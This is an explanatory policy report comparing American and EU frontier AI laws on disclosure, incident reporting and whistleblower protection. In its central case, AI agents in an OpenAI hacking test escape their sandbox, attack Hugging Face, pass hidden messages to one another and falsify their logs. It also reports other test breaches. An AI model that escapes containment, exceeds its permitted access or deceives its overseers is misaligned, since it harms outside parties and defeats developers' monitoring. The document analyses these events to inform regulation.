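Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argue that the law should regulate companies rather than individual models. A developer would be covered based on a measure such as its total spending on AI research and development, regardless of how much computation any one model took. Much of the danger comes from a company's conduct, such as how it guards its weights and what it lets unreleased models do, and rules about individual models fit these activities poorly. The attack on Hugging Face supports the argument, since it resulted from the way OpenAI contained its agents, and a regulator would have learned very little about that from how much computation one model took.

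Under this approach, distillation inside a large company also doesn't affect whether the rules apply, because the company is covered whatever size of model it produces. But a spending test on its own would also cover a bank that spends billions on fraud detection. To exclude the bank, legislators have to define frontier work, and the easiest definition refers to the model.

The FRONTIER Act is a compromise of this kind. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes the bill's sponsor, Representative Obernolte, as saying it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". The bill covers only companies that meet the spending threshold and have a model above 10^26, so it would not cover a laboratory that spent $10 billion on many smaller models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would cover that laboratory. The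 main risk in relying on company size is that a small firm could find a cheap way to develop a dangerous ability, and neither approach would cover it.

### Testing what models can do

The EU's underlying test is capability. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* quotes the definition, under which a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. Crossing the computation threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets this test. The standard rises automatically as the technology advances, which is convenient but not always right. A model that can help someone make a pathogen in 2026 will be just as dangerous in 2028, when it no longer ranks among the most advanced.

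A law could define which models it covers by naming the dangerous ability directly. Someone would then have to test every plausible model for that ability, and a low score might only mean that the testers had failed to bring out the model's full ability. A developer that wanted to avoid being covered would have little reason to test thoroughly.

The American state laws consider capability only after computation and revenue have determined which large developers they cover. A covered developer's safety framework must define the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. This order is sensible, but it lets each company write its own test and leaves out models that never pass the computation threshold. For those models, the EU's power to designate a smaller model is the better safeguard, provided the Commission notices the model in time.

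Even a law with a good capability test can miss specialised models if it defines the models it covers too narrowly. The American texts cover only "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and design for general use. Evo 2, a 2025 model from the Arc Institute that works with DNA sequences, is not general in that sense, though its training took about 2 × 10^24 operations by the formula's estimate. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but none of the state laws kept it.

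### Open-weight models

The American texts do not exempt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Under SB 53 and the laws that copy it, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing the weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing the weights of an existing model could also count as a "substantial modification", so a developer that had offered the model only through its own website might have to assess it again. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would forbid any release, including open-source release, unless the developer complied with a federal evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

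The EU exempts developers from some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open licence and make its weights, architecture and information on use public. The European Commission (2025) sets out these conditions in its guidelines. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

Most people who modify a downloaded model fall outside all these rules. In the EU, they become providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and even then they have to document only their changes. SB 1047 would have set its fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 appears to cover only developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of any of these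 amounts.

Crowell & Moring's lawyers read the state laws as applying to any developer, including those abroad, whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois. But the developer must still exceed the computation threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. That implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the American threshold and a third of the European one. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. On these computation figures, neither model would come under the American laws. In the EU both would be general-purpose models, and the Commission would have to designate them before the stricter duties applied.

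## What developers must publish

Most of the duties these laws place on covered companies are to write and publish documents. For example, California's SB 53, the only American frontier AI law whose duties are already in effect, requires a safety framework for the whole company and a model report for each new model.

### One model under SB 53

Suppose a company that earned $2 billion last year begins training a model called Heron, using more than 10^26 operations. The company is then a large frontier developer and has the duties set out in California's SB 53, which is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

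The company must immediately publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it chooses safeguards after testing a model against those thresholds, and how it reviews the results before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, the response to critical safety incidents, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. The remaining subjects are the technical standards the company follows, its internal governance, and how it updates the framework.

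The word "approaches" is loose, so a company could arguably address the use of outside assessors by saying that it seldom uses any. But it must "implement" and "comply with" whatever it writes.

Some months before release, the company's engineers start using Heron to write code. The company does not have to tell the public. It sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

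The developer must publish the model report before or when it releases Heron. The report must include a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else they did to follow the framework. A smaller frontier developer must publish only the basic details, which would fit on one page and need not mention danger. Because the report can come out at release, outsiders may first read about the risks when customers already have the model.

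If the company later modifies Heron substantially, it must publish a new report, but the company describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

The company may redact either document to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material. It must also keep the full text for five years, but it does not have to send it to anyone.

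SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers even statements that developers aren't required to make, so it would apply if an executive falsely claimed in an interview that outside biologists had tested Heron. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Legislators added this exception while narrowing the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller one that published nothing would apparently face no fine under it.

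### What the public sees and what only regulators see

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment replaced the original disclosure rules in New York's RAISE Act with California's framework requirements and added a model report. New York's wording is slightly stricter, requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject. The text from the New York State Legislature also allows the supervising office to consider further publication requirements, and developers need the office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months.

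Illinois follows the same model. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need a framework until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Summaries of the risks from internal use go to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

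The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government a larger role in writing the rules. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of July 2026, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and would define which changes to a model require a new report. Developers could still redact what they publish, but would have to send the department an unredacted copy. The bill is weaker than SB 53 on false statements. It covers only statements that a developer makes in a model report and knows to be inaccurate or misleading, so it would not apply to the executive in the interview.

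The European Union relies more on the regulator than on the public to oversee developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can show they comply with the AI Act by signing its July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance another way. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries of these documents only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Act itself also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, a requirement that SB 53 lacks.

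| Document | California and New York | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions; full text to the Commerce Department | Full text to the AI Office; public summary if necessary |
| Model report | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions; full text to the Commerce Department | Full text to the AI Office; public summary if necessary |
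| Summary of risks from internal use | State agency only | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who ask to receive it | No separate document |

Under the American texts, the public therefore cannot see what happens before release, when a model may be at its least understood. The public cannot read the internal-use summaries, which are the documents most likely to discuss a risk like the Hugging Face attack. California exempts them from its public records law. It lets officials forward incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature, but the clause allowing this does not mention the summaries. New York expressly allows its office to share the summaries with other government bodies.

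There are decent reasons to keep these summaries secret. A candid account of how an unreleased model escaped its monitoring could help a thief or a rival, and a company would write a less candid one if it expected it to be published. But if the summaries stay secret, someone in government has to read and understand them, and SB 53 does not say what the Office of Emergency Services should do if one is alarming.

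### How publication is supposed to change conduct

Publishing a safety framework makes its promises enforceable. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety policy mainly risked embarrassment. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of a framework. If Heron's framework commits the company to having outside testers examine every model before release, and the company skips them to meet a launch date, the state can seek a penalty without proving that Heron was dangerous.

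Publication also lets insurers, large customers and prospective employees compare companies and see, for example, which developers commit to outside testing. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies often respond to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. One company's commitment also makes it harder for its rivals to call the same commitment impractical.

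Legislators can also learn from the documents, a hope expressed in the California report. If every framework leaves out the same risk, that is a reason to legislate on it. The legislature made the reports compulsory partly because, according to SB 53's findings, the leading developers published frameworks voluntarily while others reported inconsistently. According to CSIS, the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. This made them easier to pass and meant that the best-known developers had to change little.

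### The developer writes its own standard

All three effects depend on what the framework contains. Under the state laws, the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards and can revise both. Enforcement may even encourage vagueness, because a company that makes a specific, more useful promise is easier to sue. Suppose one framework promises that ten outside biologists will spend a month trying to get dangerous help from each model, while another promises "safeguards appropriate to the level of risk". The Attorney General can check whether the first company kept its promise, but would struggle to prove that the second company's safeguards were not appropriate.

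The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned wording of this kind. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had placed the model in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this category required special safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

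OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests had found no such autonomy in this model, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it and relied on substitutes. It also conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

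OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and ran the tests that decided whether it applied. It published its interpretation with the model the rule was supposed to govern. OpenAI may well be right about what it meant, but a regulator that had written the same sentence could at least have settled its meaning beforehand. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

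A developer can also withdraw a promise openly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. The third version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also said that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that no company could easily provide the safeguards for the highest risk levels alone. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

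The argument about competitors is strong, because a company that pauses alone loses a great deal and may achieve little. But that was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge, and a commitment that lapses when competition becomes intense gives the least protection when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners. The company's reasoning supports a common rule that binds every developer much better than it supports each developer writing its own.

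SB 53 would not have stopped the change. Anthropic had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the California law. TensorFeed reports that Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and that OpenAI adopted a similar division in May 2026. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have lawfully removed it by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law's ban on false statements covers voluntary policies, since they describe how a company manages catastrophic risk, but publicly dropping a promise is not a false statement.

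The European Code goes a little further. Its signatories, including Anthropic, must define acceptable systemic risk in advance, and they commit to continue developing or supplying a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They choose the definition themselves, but the AI Office sees it in full and can challenge it.

### The quality of what companies publish

Stelling and colleagues, who work at or with the non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was not due to scientific difficulty.

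Vague wording and gaps may explain why these documents are hard to enforce. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major decisions, including whether to pause development. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation. SB 53's 30-day rule should at least make such changes more visible.

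These scores are harsh partly because of the criteria, which SaferAI staff helped to develop. Young industries rarely meet aviation's standards, and the scoring measures whether a commitment appears on paper, which may differ from what the company does. The scores also don't measure legal compliance, so a framework could score 18% and still satisfy SB 53, which requires only that a company describe its approach to each subject. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of the frameworks with the statutes since the California law took effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found few external assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks, and noted that frameworks rarely contain the numerical risk limits common in aviation and nuclear power.

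The best-known measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each, such as whether a developer discloses its training data, computing resources, risks and effects on users. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). IBM scored 95. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and the same article says they disclosed nothing about their models' data or risks, or about how they reduced those risks.

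Part of the fall reflects a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators, set stricter standards for several, and assessed some companies for the first time. The index came out in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline for the law but cannot show whether the law works. Even perfect compliance might not raise the scores much, because many indicators cover subjects that SB 53 leaves out, such as training data and environmental impact. The gap between 95 and 14 still shows that companies in the same industry, facing much the same commercial pressures, made very different choices about what to disclose voluntarily.

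### Objections to publication

Developers worry about trade secrets. A detailed account of how a company tests a model can reveal what it has learned about training one, and competitors read these documents closely. The redaction clauses largely address this concern, but they may let developers withhold too much. In California, the developer decides what is a secret and does not have to show the state the full text, so an official who suspects that a redaction hides an embarrassing test result has to start an investigation to find out. The FRONTIER Act's rule that the regulator receives an unredacted copy seems better, provided the regulator can keep it safe.

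Security is a more serious worry, because a report that explains exactly which safeguards failed could serve as instructions for an attacker. All these texts let developers withhold such details. A report would still be useful if it said that outside testers defeated a safeguard in 3 of 40 attempts but left out the three methods. The FRONTIER Act also lets a developer delay a model report if it supplies the model confidentially for security reasons, as long as the Commerce Department receives the report by deployment.

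The complaint about paperwork applies less to the state laws than to most regulation. A developer can include its model report in the system card it would probably publish anyway, and the heavier duties apply only to large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine says the laws of California, New York and Illinois are substantially harmonised and amount to a de facto national standard, so one framework may satisfy all three. The burden would grow if states added incompatible requirements, or if legal drafting took developers' effort away from testing.

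The worry that regulation protects the largest companies applies to disclosure too. In August 2026 OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that stronger rules could protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors. That suspicion about OpenAI's motives is fair, but publishing a framework and a system card costs little for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

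Legal liability could also lead companies to disclose less. Any voluntary detail in a report might turn out to be misleading, so a cautious lawyer will advise leaving it out. SB 53's good-faith exception reduces that risk, and the statute encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in their reports. But it does not require them to do so, and a developer can comply by publishing only the minimum.

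## Reporting incidents and protecting employees who raise concerns

A model report describes what a developer knew when it released a model. To learn about problems that occur after release, or out of public view before it, governments rely on incident reports and on employees willing to speak up.

Incident reporting has five steps. First, the developer's staff or software detect an event. Somebody at the company then classifies it by deciding whether it meets the legal definition of an incident. If it does, the company sends a report. An official triages the report by working out how urgent it is and who else needs to know. Finally, the government publishes a summary so that legislators and other developers can learn from the event. A failure at one step hides the event from everyone further along, so a short reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer never noticed the event or decided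 that it didn't meet the definition.

### California's definition and deadlines

The text of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
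4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the deception clause can apply before anybody is hurt or anything is damaged.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The report describes the event briefly and states its date, why it qualifies as an incident, and whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

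The office must review every report from a developer, but it can choose whether to review those filed by members of the public. SB 53 sets no deadline for these reviews and doesn't say what should follow. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* lists the triage of incident information among the design choices California faces as it implements the law. From 2027, anonymised summaries will go to the legislature and the governor, though with so few large developers, readers may be able to guess which companies are involved.

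New York's definition of a reportable incident is almost identical to California's, but its reporting deadline is much shorter. The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents by their results. Serious harm to property or the environment is enough, whereas California requires more than $1 billion in damage when the only harm is to property. The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines according to the type of harm.

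| Text | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | The state office that supervises developers |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 for deaths; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

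The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors. SB 53 already allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

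### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems and confined them to an isolated environment. It told them to hack, but not to attack another company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, having reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

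Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July, describing more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own testing. It found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* reports that OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

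OpenAI then gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, limited access to investigate. Their findings came out in late August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board where they left one another secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some agents also faked parts of their activity logs. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

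OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The reporting process therefore failed at detection, and the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

The extent of the failure is harder to judge. The outside investigators examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore provides good evidence about what the agents did, but little about the company's conduct.

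### Why the attack fell below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Most of the law's definition of a reportable incident clearly supports Snow's position.

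The clause on model weights applies only if there is death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported either, so it would not apply even if the agents had copied a frontier model.

The clause on catastrophic risk comes closer to covering the attack. The law's definition of that risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. The attack fit both descriptions, but the harm fell far short of the law's thresholds for casualties and property damage, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

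OpenAI also lost control of its models, but the clause on loss of control again requires death or injury.

The deception clause is the difficult one, and press accounts tend to omit or simplify it. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, which is narrower than KQED's statement that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test measured hacking. A company could reply that a hacking test with the filters off invites a model to get around controls of every kind, but such a test is hardly designed to measure a model's skill at faking logs to mislead its own developer.

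The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a matter of judgement. Hundreds of agents joined an attack while some falsified records, which looks like decent evidence of that risk, but models with their filters off may behave quite differently from the versions customers use. The office did not explain in either of its statements how it read this clause, and Snow gave his view about two weeks before METR's findings came out. His conclusion was right on three of the clauses and at least arguable on deception.

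SB 53 leaves the first decision on such questions to the developer. If a company reads the deception clause narrowly, it files no report, and officials cannot challenge that reading unless someone else reveals the event.

### Delays before anyone is told

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it, so a shorter deadline would have made no difference. Delays in other cases were much longer.

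On 18 June 2026, AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, and the Australian government received notice on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The notice came 10 to 40 days after the discovery, depending on the exact date in August. A 48-hour deadline running from discovery would have removed most of that wait, but it could not have shortened the period of at least 44 days before the discovery. Such a deadline may even give developers a reason not to look hard for incidents.

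On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, at least three months before the announcement. When only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted containment failures, KQED pointed out that other companies' silence did not mean they had had none. Meta later disclosed incidents of its own.

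### Proposed repairs

Recommendations California published in November would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to report more kinds of incidents, according to CalMatters. Two days after discovering an incident, a company may know only that an agent reached a system it should not have. That is enough for a first notice, and SB 53 already lets developers amend a report as they learn more.

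The wider definition matters more than the deadline. Under California's reading of the law, OpenAI would still not have had to report the Hugging Face attack if the state had introduced only the 48-hour rule before July.

OpenAI proposed its own amendment on 22 August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company as asking the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This addresses detection, the first failure in the Hugging Face case, and would apply before release. But the wording is about harm to outsiders, so it would not clearly cover agents that deceive their developer inside its own network. A government would probably want to know about that deception before the agents reach anyone else's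 network.

Other proposals list the events that developers must report, so that nobody has to measure the harm first. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has drawn up one such list. Another is in the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in June. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* explains that developers would have seven days to report any of the following:

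- a model that tries to evade human oversight or resist shutdown;
- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft;
- abilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI on its own;
- other risks, including those from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

The Commerce Department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours. The Hugging Face attack would fit the item on evading oversight even though nobody was hurt. But the bill would cover only models the department had designated as capable enough to pose significant risks, so an unreleased model might not be covered until the department knew about it.

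A law that lists reportable incidents still has to define them. A model that keeps working on a task because it misread an instruction to stop has arguably resisted shutdown. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled four years later. AI legislators who leave the definition to a regulator could wait just as long, so they have a good reason to put at least a few concrete examples in the statute.

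### Near misses and the risk of too many reports

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, in line with the research literature on safety, but notes that experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident by July 2025.

Aviation shows why near misses are worth collecting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

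The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes, but few wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA removes names before sharing the lessons. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. Airlines still have to report accidents separately to the authorities.

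Incident reporting for AI could work on the same two levels, with compulsory reports of serious incidents to a regulator and protected reports of near misses to a body that cannot punish anyone. The protection would need tight limits. A pilot who reports a missed altitude has little to gain from missing another, but a developer that saves months by testing carelessly could keep doing so and use each report to avoid punishment. Aviation's exclusion of deliberate violations is a useful model, provided it also covers a company that knows its containment is weak and carries on.

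AI would also produce many more near-miss reports, because agents generate enormous quantities of logs and software could turn every oddity in them into a report. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day and its controls block a forbidden action in one out of every 10,000. A duty to report each blocked action would produce 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year, from a single company. Officials would stop reading them, so a report of a real escape would go unread too.

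A duty to report only the occasions when an agent actually exceeded its permitted limits would be manageable. California says in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If five developers each reported 80 such events a year, the state would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week, which a small office could read in full. Developers could report blocked attempts as monthly totals, so the state could see whether the number was rising. Regulators could be swamped if developers had to report every anomaly, but that concern doesn't justify waiting until somebody is injured to require a report.

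### Whom California protects

Aviation's incident reporting system works partly because individuals can report without their employer's permission. If an AI developer classifies an event as too minor to report, an employee may be the only person who can tell the government otherwise.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from using rules or contracts to stop "covered employees" from disclosing certain information, or retaliating against them for doing so. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. The final text confirms that eligibility is narrow. It covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which leaves out most of a developer's staff. SB 1047 would also have protected contractors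 and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks.

SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for employees its own protections don't cover, so "illusion" is too strong a word. The general law already protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of the law, according to the digest in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It doesn't protect those who report conduct that is dangerous but legal.

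Suppose three people notice that a developer's AI agents are sending one another hidden messages. The first is a safety researcher who assesses loss of control. SB 53 protects her if she reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The second is an engineer who maintains the servers. He is probably not a covered employee, so the law protects him if he reasonably believes that the company is violating its safety framework or another legal duty, but not if he merely thinks the situation is dangerous. The third works for an outside testing firm under contract. SB 53 does not protect her because she is a contractor, although outside testers are among the people most likely to see such problems.

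SB 53 protects even the researcher only when she discloses to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the incident reports. She could use the office's public reporting system, but any protection would have to come from the general whistleblower law.

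Unless an employee can point to a violation of SB 53, her concern must also involve a danger from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. But she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, and does not have to wait for any harm.

### Internal channels and going to court

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for covered employees to raise such concerns anonymously, provided they act in good faith. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. Its officers and directors must receive the reports and responses at least once a quarter, but any officer or director whom an employee accuses of wrongdoing does not receive that report.

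This matters because a concern can easily stop with a middle manager who has a launch date to meet. Once directors have seen a warning, they cannot claim that nobody told them. But the company investigates itself, and a researcher on a team of six may doubt that a complaint about the team's work will stay anonymous. California's suit alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. A complaints channel would be of little use at a company that did this.

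If a company retaliates, SB 53 gives the few employees it covers solid rights in court. The employee has to show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the more demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. The judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, considering whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. An employee who wins can also recover reasonable legal fees.

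California's November recommendations would extend the protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. The case for including former employees is strong. They know what happened and no longer depend on the company for a salary, but they may still depend on it for shares or a reference. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's departure agreements had threatened former employees with the loss of vested equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms, but a change in the law would protect former employees more securely than the company's promise.

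### Employee protection in Congress

The broadest federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees and independent contractors throughout the AI industry, including at companies too small to count as frontier developers. They would be protected when reporting violations of federal law, security lapses that might let foreigners steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if that danger was not catastrophic. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department did not decide in time. Employers could not make workers waive these rights.

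For a while in 2026, it seemed the main federal AI bill might include similar protection. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office explains in its *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* that the draft prohibited retaliation against employees and independent contractors who reported violations of federal AI law. The remedies included reinstatement and double back pay with interest.

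The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month later, dropped the whole section. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, calls the omission odd because the bill would create a confidential channel that accepts incident reports from the public as well as developers. An employee could use that channel, but the bill would not stop her employer from firing her for it.

The bill could also weaken California's existing protection for employees. It would displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the sponsor's summary names SB 53 among the laws affected. SB 53's rules on retaliation are in a separate chapter of the state's Labor Code and might survive. But they partly protect the right to report violations of SB 53's other duties, so they would cover less if federal law displaced those duties.

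## Independent audits of developers

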